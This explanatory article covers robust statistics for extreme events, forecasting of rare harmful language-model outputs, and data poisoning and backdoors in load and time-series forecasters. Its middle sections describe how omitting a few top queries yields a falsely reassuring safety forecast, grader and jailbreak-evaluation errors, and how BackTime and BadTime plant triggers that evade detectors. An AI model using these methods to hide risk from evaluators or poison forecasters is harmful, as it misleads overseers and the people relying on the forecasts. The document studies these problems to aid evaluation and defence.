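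#### Reducing the weight of low floods on UK rivers

Huet and Prosdocimi tested whether density power divergence could handle low floods without a separate outlier test. They used yearly peak flows from UK gauging stations with between 46 and 69 years of data. The Grubbs-Beck procedure had led them to label 4% to 9% of the peaks as potentially influential low floods. Their reference was a maximum likelihood fit without those floods. The 100-year levels at four stations, in cubic metres per second, were:

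| Station | Maximum likelihood, low floods removed | Maximum likelihood, all floods | α = 0.1, all floods | α = 0.3, all floods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10001 | 103.3 | 97.6 | 96.8 | 95.1 |
| 50014 | 79.5 | 56.5 | 57.8 | 60.8 |
| 69028 | 381.8 | 301.7 | 309.8 | 334.4 |
| 71011 | 159.6 | 153.4 | 153.6 | 159.4 |

At station 69028, including the low floods reduces the 100-year level by 80. Setting α to 0.3 recovers about two fifths of that difference and changes the fitted shape from −0.08 to 0.01. At station 71011, where the low floods were far below the rest, α = 0.3 recovers almost the whole difference. At station 10001, both robust fits move slightly further from the reference.

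The usual choice of α = 0.1 changes little at any of the four stations, because low floods that are only moderately improbable keep most of their weight. Real protection requires a higher α, which performs worse on clean data than α = 0.1 does.

Moving closer to the reference may not be an improvement, either. Nobody knows the true 100-year flood at these stations, and deleting the low floods instead of recording them as "less than" a threshold makes large floods look slightly more frequent than they are. The results show that the robust method has part of the same effect as removing the low floods, which is useful if removing them was right.

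### The heatwave above the upper bound

In late June 2021, a heatwave in the US Pacific Northwest and western Canada broke temperature records by large margins and killed hundreds of people. Weather centres had forecast it well several days ahead. But many statistical models fitted to data from earlier summers implied that such temperatures were impossible.

Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the unexplainable*, fitted GEV distributions to the highest summer temperatures at 438 US stations from 1950 to 2020. They then checked how many stations had exceeded their fitted upper bounds in 2021. Each model in the table adds something to the one above it:

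| Model | Stations above the upper bound in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Each station separately, with a greenhouse gas trend | over 38% |
| Also includes drought, El Niño and urbanization | over 28% |
| Also makes nearby stations' distributions similar | 10.3% |
| Also accounts for heatwaves hitting many stations at once | 3.4% |

An upper bound is hard to estimate from one station because it depends strongly on the shape. With a location of 35 °C and a scale of 2 °C, a shape of −0.25 gives an upper bound of 43 °C, while −0.15 gives about 48 °C. That difference of 0.1 is only slightly more than one standard error in the maximum likelihood fits to the UK rivers, which had records of roughly similar length. Combining stations helps because a hot summer at one can show what is possible at another.

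The improvement from 38% to 3.4% is impressive, but staying below an upper bound is a lenient test. A model with no upper bound would pass at every station, even if it gave the heatwave a probability of one in a billion. Zhang and colleagues also developed their model after the heatwave, so they knew what it had to explain, even though they left the 2021 temperatures out of the fit. An earlier version without urbanization had failed at 9.4% of stations. However, the upper bounds in the table are median estimates, and the 95% intervals of the final model included the 2021 temperatures at every station.

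Zhang and colleagues describe a disagreement among researchers about whether to include the heatwave when fitting the distribution. Philip and colleagues (2021) included it and concluded that the event would have been virtually impossible without human-caused climate change. Bercos-Hickey and colleagues (2022) found that including it made the GEV fit poorly at many stations, which suggests that the 2021 temperatures came from a different distribution than those of earlier summers. The poor fit is a reason to doubt the model rather than the temperature readings, since hundreds of stations recorded the heat. By contrast, no neighbouring station recorded the suspicious spikes in Paris.

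Rejecting every reading above the fitted upper bound would have discarded true temperatures at more than a third of the stations, and weather services have made the same kind of error with real storms. Fitting with density power divergence can have a similar effect. Above the upper bound the density f is zero, so f^α is zero too, and a new record there can leave the fitted bound unchanged. This can't happen with maximum likelihood, because a single observation above the bound makes the probability of the whole dataset zero. The bound has to rise until the new record fits, whether the record is true or false.

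## Forecasting rare language model behaviour from the highest test scores

Developers of language models have the flood engineer's problem on a much larger scale. They may test a new model on a thousand queries before users send it billions, so a one-in-a-million query that produces a dangerous answer will probably be missing from the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed forecasting such failures by fitting a line to the ten highest test scores and extending it. In a test of 1,000 queries, the other 990 scores affect the forecast only by being lower than those ten.

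### Turning test answers into a forecast

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal 999 times and dangerous instructions once. Jones and colleagues define a query's *elicitation probability*, p, as the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even if every answer in the test was a refusal, p distinguishes queries that came close to producing the behaviour from those that had almost no chance of doing so.

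Their *Gumbel-tail method* has five steps:

1. Measure p for each of m test queries.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. Probabilities of 0.0001, 0.01, 0.5 and 0.9 become −2.2, −1.5, 0.4 and 2.3.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the *survival probability* of each, the share of all possible queries that would score higher. For the jth-highest score, this is j/(m + 1).
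4. Fit a straight line by least squares: log(survival probability) = aQ + b, where Q is the score.
5. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n exceeds, where n is the number of queries expected after release.

At that score the survival probability is 1/n, so

log(1/n) = aQ + b

−log n = aQ + b

Q = −(log n + b)/a

and the forecast probability is p = exp(−exp(−Q)). The formula in Jones and colleagues' paper has a minus sign in front of b, which looks like a misprint. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, who later tested the method, give the plus sign. They also inferred the j/(m + 1) in step 3 from the points that Jones and colleagues plotted.

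The straight line is an assumption, which extreme value theory justifies far enough into the tail if the highest scores behave like those of a Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues expect this mostly by analogy with the way a language model's errors shrink as training continues, so the case for the method depends on how well it forecasts.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main test covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote about 100,000 queries on each, and Jones and colleagues calculated how likely each query was to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku or the base versions of these models produce a specific sentence containing key information. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. For comparison, they used what they call the log-normal method, which fits a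 bell curve to all the test scores.

They also forecast how many queries have an elicitation probability above some threshold, and the chance of at least one bad answer if the model answers every query once. That chance can be high even if each query is very unlikely to produce a bad answer. It is 63% for 100,000 queries that each have an elicitation probability of 0.00001.

| | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
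|---|---|---|
| Highest probability: average error, in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Highest probability: share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Share of queries above a threshold: average error | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one bad answer: average error | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gumbel-tail forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 2,500.

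For forecasts about 10,000 queries, increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average error from 2.2 orders of magnitude to 1.3, while the log-normal method barely improved. Jones and colleagues warn that, because their method uses only ten elicitation probabilities, "the forecasts are sensitive to stochasticity in the specific evaluation set".

The Gumbel-tail forecasts are too low 34% of the time. An unbiased method would be too low about half the time, so these forecasts tend to be too high. That is the safer direction for errors, and part of the bias comes from the method itself. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the estimates in step 3 make the top scores look slightly less rare than they typically are, so the fitted scores rise too fast with rarity. Even if the true tail is perfectly straight, the average forecast for 100 times as many queries as in the test equals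 the score expected from 460 times as many.

A model can word dangerous help in many ways, so in a smaller test Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. The forecasts had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest probability in the test would stay the highest. However, these forecasts covered at most 10,000 queries, and in every experiment the test queries came from the same source as the ones to be forecast.

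### Forecasts for real prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on 85,601 prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They measured how likely 11 open models were to begin their answer with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all 11. With 44 test prompts, the highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast, depending on the model, and the error did not consistently rise or fall with model size.

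These factors are each model's worst result across the numbers of prompts tested, and 44 prompts is less than half the size of the smallest test set Jones and colleagues used. The method would presumably have done better with 1,000. But its forecasts tended to be too high for machine-written queries and too low for human-written ones, so a developer can't rely on the upward bias as a safety margin.

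Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast error into parts, three of which can occur even when every measurement is correct. The first is noise from having only a few scores, which has the same pattern for every model. The second is curvature, because the true tail may bend away from the line in either direction. The third arises when the test contains no examples of a rare and dangerous kind of query, which always makes the forecast too low.

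### One wrong score among ten

The following numbers are constructed for illustration. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries, and the jth-highest score is −1.5 − ln(j)/3. The top query then has an elicitation probability of 0.011 and the tenth has 0.000064. The ten points lie exactly on a line with a = −3 and b = −11.41, so for 100,000 queries

Q = (11.51 − 11.41)/3 ≈ 0.035, and p = exp(−exp(−0.035)) ≈ 0.38

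The table shows what happens to this forecast after various errors, refitting the line each time.

| Test data | Forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries |
|---|---|
| All correct | 0.38 |
| Top query recorded as 0.03 instead of 0.011 | 0.58 |
| Top query recorded as 0.9 | 0.999997 |
| Top query missing | 0.18 |
| Top three queries missing | 0.05 |
| Grader wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers to every query | 0.16 |

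The false 0.9 does so much damage partly because the conversion in step 2 moves the top score up by 3.75, while the ten correct scores span only 0.77. Least squares also uses the score as the point's horizontal position, so the false score increases the point's leverage. The top query's leverage is already 0.57 with correct data, and the false value raises it to 0.99, close to the value of 1 at which the line would have to pass exactly through the point.

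A forecast near 1 is likely to make somebody check the top query. The missing queries are more worrying, because a forecast of 0.05 looks ordinary and the remaining data are all correct. A developer who wanted a reassuring forecast could get one by leaving out just three queries in 1,000.

False alarms lower the forecast in the last row, even though they add about 0.001 to every probability. This addition barely changes the top query's probability (0.0113 becomes 0.0123) but raises the tenth's about 17-fold. The ten scores end up closer together, so the line predicts a smaller rise beyond them.

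### Where wrong scores come from

The calculation based on one fixed sentence needs no grader, but any broader definition of harm does. The grader is usually another language model or a simple text search. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) sent unchanged harmful requests to a model many times and reported a success rate of 100% when the grader only searched for refusal phrases, but 50% when a language model judged the answers. An informal manual review put the rate at about 42%.

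Focusing on the highest scores makes this problem worse, because it selects the grader's mistakes along with the dangerous answers. If a grader wrongly gives a high probability to five of 1,000 queries, those five can make up half of the ten highest scores that determine the line. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found a similar effect in comparisons of attacks on language models. Evaluators normally count an attack as successful if the grader flags any of its attempts, which favours attacks that make many attempts. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correcting for false positives.

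**Leaked queries.** If a model's training data includes test queries paired with refusals, the model may learn to refuse those exact queries. If this happens to the top three, the forecast falls to 0.05, just as if they were missing. Nobody seems to have measured how leaks affect these forecasts, but there is good evidence that the exact wording matters. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 25 non-adversarial rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. A model that reliably refuses a leaked query could therefore still give a harmful answer to a close paraphrase.

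**Unrepresentative queries.** Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens if users send different kinds of queries from those in the test, and they point out that real adversaries adapt to the model. Schwarzer and Niekum tested this in a game in which a small model has to keep a password secret. When the test and later prompts came from the same mixture of tricks, the forecast of the highest leak probability was typically off by 1.8 orders of magnitude. The error was 3.7 orders of magnitude when the test contained only the mildest kind of trick and the later prompts contained the others.

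### Measuring each query more precisely

Random sampling can also make scores wrong. In the constructed example, the tenth query produces a bad answer about once in 16,000 attempts. A developer who samples 100 answers per query will almost certainly see no bad answers from it and record p as zero, which has no finite score. The top query would produce about one bad answer in 100 samples, but has roughly an 11% chance of producing three or more. An estimate of 0.03 like the one in the table is therefore quite possible even if the grader makes no mistakes.

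Angell and colleagues greatly reduced this noise with *importance sampling*. They change the model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse, sample answers from this unsafe version, and then correct for the change. If the unsafe version writes k answers x₁ to x_k, the estimate is

p ≈ (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/U(xᵢ)

where h is 1 if a grader considers the answer harmful and 0 otherwise, and P and U are the probabilities that the original and unsafe versions write exactly that answer. Suppose that the unsafe version is 5,000 times as likely as the original to write each harmful answer, and that 250 of its 500 answers are harmful. The estimate is then 250/500 × 1/5,000 = 0.0001. With ordinary sampling, it would take 10,000 answers to expect even one harmful one.

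The method's estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples on harmful requests and on tests for flattery and made-up facts, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the grader's errors also carry over into the estimates.

Those errors could matter a lot for very small probabilities. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to only 1.6% of 313 requests when it always chose the most likely next word, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when each was randomly sampled 10,000 times. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would by itself produce at least one apparent failure for about 63% of requests. The true share is probably still high, since many of the estimated probabilities are well above one in 10,000, but the 74% figure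 should be treated with some caution.

#### Does it reduce the dependence on a few queries?

Better estimates of p would make the ten scores more accurate, which should help the Gumbel-tail method. But they don't change the number of queries that determine the line, and they can't replace a missing query.

Angell and colleagues also forecast the risk from unseen queries, without fitting a line. If F(τ) is the share of test queries whose elicitation probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

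1 − F(τ)^n

This forecast depends even more directly on the highest test scores. In the constructed example, no query has a probability above 0.5, so F(0.5) is 1 and the forecast is zero for any number of new queries. If one query is wrongly recorded as 0.9, F(0.5) drops to 0.999, and the forecast becomes 63% for 1,000 new queries and practically 100% for 100,000.

The forecasts did well in Angell and colleagues' experiment, but the task was easy. They pooled 7,725 rewordings and used a random 30% to forecast the other 70%, so there were only 2.3 times as many new queries as test queries. Rewordings of the same request also ended up on both sides of the split, so the test set was unlikely to lack a whole category of dangerous queries.

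### Would a different fit help?

Fitting the line to more scores may not remove the effect of a false one. If the pattern in the constructed example continues to rank 50, and the developer fits the line to 50 scores instead of ten, the false 0.9 still produces a forecast of 0.996. Using more scores can also make forecasts less accurate, because the tail is more likely to curve over a longer range. When Schwarzer and Niekum forecast how unpredictable the text of WildChat conversations would be, going from ten to 500 scores made the average error about six times as large.

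They also worked out how much a better fit could reduce the error on clean data. For a perfectly straight tail, with 44 test prompts and 891 later ones, the standard method has a mean squared error of 10.4 (in units of the tail's slope). Adjusting the estimates in step 3 reduces this to 7.1, and no method that uses only the ten scores and adapts to their level and spread can get below 5.1. The remaining error comes from chance in which queries were in the test and which were among the later prompts.

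Ten scores are also too few to check whether the tail is straight. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, fitted generalized Pareto distributions to the toxicity of language models' answers. With 2,000 prompts, 100 of them above the threshold, adding noise to a model's input seemed to raise the shape parameter by 0.28, and the fit passed a standard goodness-of-fit test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was only 0.009. Under the formula Zhou uses, the standard error of the shape with ten values would be about 0.3, which is too large to tell a bounded tail from a heavy one.

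Some forecasts don't use the top scores. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a few attempts per query to predict the share of queries that would succeed after many attempts. Every query counts towards that share, so one misgraded query should matter much less than it would in a forecast from the top scores. But this method forecasts the effect of repeated attempts at known queries, not the worst of many new queries.

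Schwarzer and Niekum instead retrain the model so that the line fits its scores better. In the password game this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold, and a gentler version reduced it about threefold on the toxic prompts. An earlier attempt on those prompts improved the forecasts only by breaking the models, which answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. Retraining doesn't protect the forecast against a misgraded or missing query either, because the developer still fits the same kind of line to the same few scores.

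Nobody seems to have published a version of the ten-score fit designed to withstand false scores. One simple option would be to use the median of the slopes between all pairs of points. In the constructed example, 36 of the 45 pairs don't involve the false 0.9, so the slope stays at −3 and the forecast stays at 0.38. But the forecast would also stay at 0.38 if the 0.9 were correct, and the developer would then be forecasting that the worst of 100,000 queries is less dangerous than one already found among the first 1,000.

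## Poisoned training data

An attacker who can edit training data may try to bias every forecast in one direction, for example so that a power company buys too much electricity. The attacker may instead plant a *backdoor*, an association that leaves normal forecasts intact but produces the attacker's chosen forecast when a particular pattern, the *trigger*, appears in the input. Comparing enough forecasts with outcomes reveals a general bias, but a backdoor can stay hidden until the attacker uses it.

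### Inflated electricity records

Power companies forecast demand, or load, partly from past loads and temperatures. The organisers of the Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2012 used a regression as their benchmark, and researchers still compare new methods with it. Luo, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *A robust support vector regression model for electric load forecasting*, give its equation, which in condensed form is

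load = constant + trend + hour + weekday + month + hour × weekday + f(T) + f(T) × hour + f(T) × month

Here T is the temperature, f(T) stands for terms in T, T² and T³, and every term has its own coefficients. The products let the effect of temperature vary, so that a warmer afternoon can raise demand in July (air conditioning) but lower it in January (heating). Luo and colleagues count 289 variables in all.

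If an attacker picks a share k of past hours at random and raises their recorded loads by a fraction p on average, the average recorded load for any hour and temperature becomes 1 + kp times the true average. Least squares estimates that average, so the coefficients and forecasts also grow by this factor on average. For example, raising 30% of the loads by 50% makes the forecasts about 15% too high.

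If forecasts are too high, the company spends money on generation and upgrades it doesn't need and has to sell off surplus electricity. If they are too low, it builds too little capacity, which raises the risk of brownouts and blackouts. An attacker who wants to cause economic damage would therefore inflate the historical values in the training data, and one who wants to cause blackouts would lower them.

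An attacker who mainly wants to distort peak forecasts can do so more efficiently by altering the hottest hours than by altering random ones. The hottest 1% of hours in a year amount to only 88 hours, but they lie at the edge of the temperature range, where they have high leverage on the T² and T³ terms. Raising only those loads by 20% would barely change the yearly average, but it could raise the forecast for the next heatwave by a large part of that 20%. The benchmark tests below all alter hours at random, so they don't measure this danger.

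#### The 2018 benchmark and its successors

Luo, Hong and Fang (2018), in *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks*, were the first to study the problem systematically. They multiplied randomly chosen loads from the 2012 competition by random factors, trained four kinds of model on the corrupted data and forecast the following year. Support vector regression was the most robust, closely followed by multiple linear regression. A neural network came third or close to it, and fuzzy interaction regression was last. All four failed when the attack was large. *Robustness of short term wind power forecasting*, a similar test of six wind power models, reached the same conclusion about very strong attacks.

 

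According to *Robustness of short term wind power forecasting*, attackers don't need large resources to falsify such data.

Support vector regression probably leads because of how it penalizes errors. It ignores errors below a set tolerance and penalizes larger ones linearly, whereas least squares penalizes the square of each error. A wildly false load therefore has no more influence on the fitted curve than a moderately false one.

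Median regression, which minimizes the sum of absolute errors, limits the pull in the same way. Luo and colleagues report that this method and a related one, which repeatedly reduces the weight of badly fitting hours, beat the earlier models but failed once an attack altered more than about 40% of the data. A constructed example shows why. Suppose the true load under given conditions averages 100 with a standard deviation of 5, and the attacker raises a share of the values by 50%:

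| Share of loads raised by 50% | Bias of least squares | Bias of median regression |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +10% | +1.6% |
| 40% | +20% | +4.8% |
| 60% | +30% | +43% |

Once the share of false loads passes the median's breakdown point of one half, median regression does worse than least squares.

Luo and colleagues' own model weights each hour before fitting a curved surface. They first run a median regression and record the size of each hour's error. The weight is e^(−u), where u is the distance of that error size from the median error size, divided by the median of all such distances. Half of the hours therefore have a u above 1 and a weight below 0.37, even when no data has been tampered with. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that some correct hours may get low weights. They found their model more accurate than the earlier robust ones in tests that altered most of the history, but the weights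 still depend on a median regression that large attacks can distort.

#### A regression tested with up to 80% false loads

Song and Wang (2025), in *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection*, let the model add a correction to any load, at a cost that hardly depends on the size of the correction. If the fitted curve misses a recorded load by r, and δ sets the cost of a correction, choosing the best correction gives a penalty of

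r²/2 if |r| ≤ √δ, and δ − δ²/(2r²) if |r| > √δ

The penalty never exceeds δ, so its slope, which measures an error's influence on the fit, shrinks towards zero for very large errors. With δ = 1, the slope at an error of 10 is 0.001, compared with 10 in least squares and 1 in median regression.

Song and Wang trained a two-stage version on hourly loads in New England from 2013 and 2014 and tested it on 2015, for eight zones and two larger areas. On clean data, its average error was 4.10% of the load, almost the same as the benchmark regression's. They then raised or lowered up to 80% of the training loads by random percentages. They say the method makes forecasts substantially more robust, but they show the results under attack only in charts, and their draft still has a placeholder for its conclusion.

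Coping with 80% false data is possible, despite the limit of one half on the breakdown point, only because each false load is wrong by a different random percentage. The true loads can then still form the densest cluster. If an attacker instead raised 80% of the loads by exactly 30%, the false loads would form a larger and equally consistent cluster, and the true loads would look like the outliers.

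### One value in 192 training windows

In the load regression, each hour is one row of data, so a false load corrupts one row. Neural forecasters usually learn from overlapping windows, each pairing a stretch of inputs with the target values that follow. With 96 input steps and 96 target steps, a window covers 192 steps, and the next window starts one step later. A value in the middle of the series appears in 192 windows, as an input in 96 and as a target in 96. A run of L altered values there affects 191 + L windows.

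An altered reading gives the model misleading evidence in training windows where it is an input, and trains the model to forecast the false value in windows where it is the target.

Values near the end of the series appear in fewer windows. The last value appears in only one, as its final target, and the last 96 values are never inputs. The newest reading therefore has the least weight in this kind of training, although it often has the most weight when the model makes a forecast. The overlap between windows also affects defences that train on separate blocks of data, because one false value can reach several blocks unless the defender splits the series before making the windows.

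### How BackTime plants a backdoor

*BackTime* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) plants backdoors in models that forecast many related series at once, such as traffic at hundreds of roadside sensors. At chosen moments in the training series, the attacker overwrites four steps with a trigger and the next seven with a target pattern, such as a cone-shaped bump. The model learns that the pattern follows the trigger. After deployment, the attacker writes a trigger into the four latest readings, and the model forecasts the target pattern.

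A small neural network generates the triggers from the preceding values, and each trigger stays within 0.2 standard deviations of the last untouched reading. Lin and colleagues train this network alongside a stand-in forecaster, so the attacker doesn't need to know which model the victim will use. They poison the moments that a clean model forecasts badly, because backdoors were easier to implant there in a preliminary test.

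They poisoned 3% of the time steps and 30% of the series, and trained three forecasters (TimesNet, FEDformer and Autoformer) to predict 12 steps from the previous 12. The table shows mean absolute errors, averaged over the three forecasters. The last two columns measure the distance between the forecast and the attacker's pattern, so a low value means a successful attack.

| Dataset | Normal error, clean training | Normal error, poisoned training | Distance from pattern, clean model without trigger | Distance from pattern, poisoned model with trigger |
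|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (PEMS03) | 17.27 | 18.23 | 35.62 | 17.52 |
| Traffic (PEMS04) | 24.34 | 22.60 | 46.82 | 26.17 |
| Traffic (PEMS08) | 19.30 | 19.67 | 40.66 | 21.48 |
| Weather | 12.75 | 8.43 | 94.43 | 15.49 |
| Electricity transformers (ETTm1) | 1.25 | 1.14 | 2.58 | 1.41 |

On the traffic data, the poisoned models followed the attacker's pattern about as closely as they normally follow real traffic. Their normal accuracy barely fell. On the weather data, it improved by a third. Poisoning is unlikely to cause such an improvement, so the errors there probably vary a lot between training runs.

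BackTime's sophisticated trigger wasn't always necessary. On PEMS03, a random trigger had no effect on TimesNet but worked almost as well as BackTime's on FEDformer, with a distance of 15.70 against 14.05 (lower means a stronger attack). On PEMS04, the random trigger worked better than BackTime's on FEDformer, with a distance of 16.67 against 25.92. For some models, repeating almost any trigger before the same pattern seems to be enough for the attack to work.

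#### What a 3% poisoning rate means

The 3% is the share of time steps at which an attack occurs, and each attack alters 11 steps. If the altered stretches don't overlap, they cover 33% of the time steps in 30% of the series, or about 10% of all values.

The share of affected windows is larger still. With 12 input and 12 output steps, each attack alters values in 34 windows. Only one has the whole trigger at the end of its input and the whole pattern at the start of its target. Six more contain the whole trigger as input and part of the pattern as a target, and the other 27 don't train the model to link the two. If the attacker chose the moments at random, about 64% of all training windows would contain at least one altered value. Attacks on hard-to-forecast moments probably cluster, which would lower that figure, but a defender who discarded every affected window could still lose much of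 the data.

### Longer forecasts with BadTime

BackTime works on forecasts of 12 steps, or one hour of traffic data. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended backdoors to forecasts of 720 steps, or 30 days of hourly data. It spreads the trigger over the series that most influence the target, placing each part at the delay where that series correlates most strongly with the target. For instance, if temperature affects electricity demand several hours later, the temperature part of the trigger goes several hours before the end of the input.

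They also mix two kinds of poisoned example. In some, the true future already resembles the attacker's pattern, which makes the association easy to learn. In others, the true future looks very different, so the model can fit the false target only by relying on the trigger.

Xiang and colleagues tested six forecasters on seven datasets covering electricity, weather and exchange rates, mostly with 96 input and 96 output steps. The average distance from the attacker's pattern was 0.288 with BadTime and 0.673 with BackTime, and BadTime raised the average error on clean inputs by only 0.7%. They tested longer horizons with one forecaster, TimesNet, on one set of hourly electricity transformer data:

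| Forecast steps | Distance from pattern, clean model | Distance, BackTime | Distance, BadTime | Normal error, clean model | Normal error, BadTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.781 | 0.750 | 0.336 | 0.424 | 0.435 |
| 192 | 0.848 | 0.768 | 0.465 | 0.464 | 0.459 |
| 336 | 0.904 | 0.781 | 0.467 | 0.470 | 0.474 |
| 720 | 0.960 | 0.857 | 0.505 | 0.493 | 0.508 |

The attacker's pattern fills only the first 396 of each forecast's 720 steps (55%), and the distance for the remaining steps is measured against the true values. The attack also poisoned 10% of the training examples. Xiang and colleagues report that 1% is enough, but they showed this in a separate test with 96-step forecasts, so their results don't establish that an attacker can control a 720-step forecast by poisoning 1% of the data.

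### Who could carry out these attacks

BackTime requires only the ability to edit data, but the attacker must edit both the history before training and the latest readings afterwards. Someone who controls sensors could do both, since new readings are later used for training. However, attacking 30% of the series in PEMS03 would mean controlling about 107 roadside sensors. Someone falsifying readings live also couldn't select the moments that a model will forecast badly, because BackTime identifies those in hindsight. A more plausible attacker is someone who can edit a stored dataset, such as its publisher or an employee, but they would still need access to the live readings later.

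BadTime needs far less access after deployment. In the main tests, the attacker altered 14 readings in each of two series. But BadTime assumes much more control before deployment, because the attacker is the outside company to which the victim sends its data and model design for training.

That control lets the attacker give the backdoor extra weight during training and keep adjusting the trigger as the model learns. When Xiang and colleagues replaced their training objective with a standard one, the distance from the pattern rose from 0.312 to 0.561, so the attack lost about half of its effect, measured against a clean model. The attacker can also falsify a reading in one training window and leave it correct in the next. Someone who edits the series itself can't do this, so BadTime's poisoning rates of 10% or 1% of examples aren't comparable with BackTime's 3% of time steps.

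An attacker who can change the latest readings could also attack a clean model, without poisoning its training data. The main comparisons in both papers give the clean model inputs without a trigger, so they don't separate the effect of the backdoor from the effect the trigger would have on a clean model. A backdoor's likely advantage is that the attacker can prepare a specific false forecast in advance.

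### Detecting and removing backdoors

Lin and colleagues ran two anomaly detectors on their poisoned data. The detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, the same detectors did somewhat better against BackTime on several datasets, averaging up to 0.80, but stayed close to guessing on most of BadTime's triggers. The detectors were much better at detecting a crude shift of three standard deviations in the same positions, so they do work, but the triggers look too much like ordinary data.

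Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TimeGuard*, adapted 13 defences from other areas of machine learning to forecasting. Three of them check inputs as they arrive. The best of these averaged only 0.55 on the same scale, and the checks made forecasting roughly 4 to 100 times slower. The other ten act before, during or after training. Here are some of their results against BackTime on PEMS03, where a *large* distance from the attacker's pattern is now the goal:

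| Defence | Normal error | Distance from attacker's pattern | Needs data known to be clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 14.2 | no |
| Spectral (removes suspicious windows) | 18.7 | 15.2 | no |
| ABL (uses training errors to find poisoned windows) | 18.8 | 14.5 | no |
| Fine-pruning (removes inactive neurons, then retrains) | 18.7 | 19.7 | yes |
| PDB (intervenes during training) | 19.0 | 22.4 | yes |
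| TimeGuard | 18.0 | 39.3 | no |

Nguyen and colleagues give two main reasons for the failures. Most series in a poisoned window are clean, so testing the whole window weakens the evidence of poisoning. Defences based on unusual training errors detect little, because the model soon fits poisoned windows as well as clean ones. Overlap between windows makes this worse by creating many partly poisoned windows that are hard to fit.

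#### How TimeGuard works

TimeGuard judges each series in each window separately and trains only on those it trusts. It starts with a small trusted set that passes two tests:

1. A second model runs time backwards and tries to reconstruct the inputs from the targets. The attacker has planted a link from trigger to pattern, which need not work in reverse, so poisoned windows tend to have larger errors.
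2. Each window is compared with its most similar neighbours. Poisoned windows contain nearly the same shapes and form tight groups, so TimeGuard keeps the windows that are less like their neighbours.

The method then gradually expands the trusted set to half of the data by adding windows that are unlike their neighbours and that the model forecasts well. When Nguyen and colleagues judged whole windows instead of separate series, the protection disappeared.

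Training with TimeGuard took 58% longer on average. TimeGuard raised the normal error by less than 3% on PEMS03, but by 14% on the electricity transformer data under the BackTime attack, where it protected the model little better than PDB did. A large distance between a model's forecasts and the attacker's pattern shows that the model has stopped following the attacker, but not that its forecasts are right. Against a random trigger on PEMS03, TimeGuard's forecasts were 104.7 away from the pattern, which could mean that the trigger still disrupted them badly.

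Selecting windows that the model forecasts well could also exclude real extremes, which are hard to forecast. A forecaster who needs accurate peaks should check them separately before adopting this defence.

#### When somebody else trained the model

TimeGuard can't help a victim who receives a finished model from an outside company. Xiang and colleagues tested whether such a victim could weaken BadTime by training the model further on its own clean data. Using 5% of the original training data removed 18% to 52% of the attack's effect, depending on the dataset. Using 50% removed 86% to 95%, but this repeats much of the work the victim paid someone else to do. Normal accuracy stayed close to that of a clean model throughout, so the victim couldn't use it to tell whether the backdoor was gone.

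Users of time-series foundation models are in a similar position. A backdoor can in principle survive this kind of reuse. Xiang and colleagues describe an earlier attack, BackTransfer, that planted one in a pretrained time-series classification model and carried it over to new tasks. Nguyen and colleagues report that TimeGuard also works when training forecasters based on foundation models, but in that setting it protects against poison in the user's own training data. If the poison was in the pretraining data, the user would have to remove its effects from the finished model, often with only a short series of clean data.

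## Measuring how sensitive a forecast is to its edge observations

A forecaster who can't be sure the data are clean can still measure how much a bad value would change the forecast. The tests range from changing one number in a spreadsheet to proving a mathematical limit, and a forecast that passes the easier ones can still be fragile. A trend line with 11 points is small enough to run all of them on.

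### Changing one value

Suppose a power company has recorded its peak demand in years 0 to 10, in megawatts. It fits a straight line by least squares and extends it to year 15. The forecast is a weighted sum of the 11 recorded values, and the weight on the value from year xᵢ is

wᵢ = 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)/Sxx

where n is the number of points, x₀ is the forecast year, x̄ is the mean of the recorded years, and Sxx is the sum of their squared distances from that mean. Here n is 11, x₀ is 15, x̄ is 5 and Sxx is 110, so the weight simplifies to (xᵢ − 4)/11.

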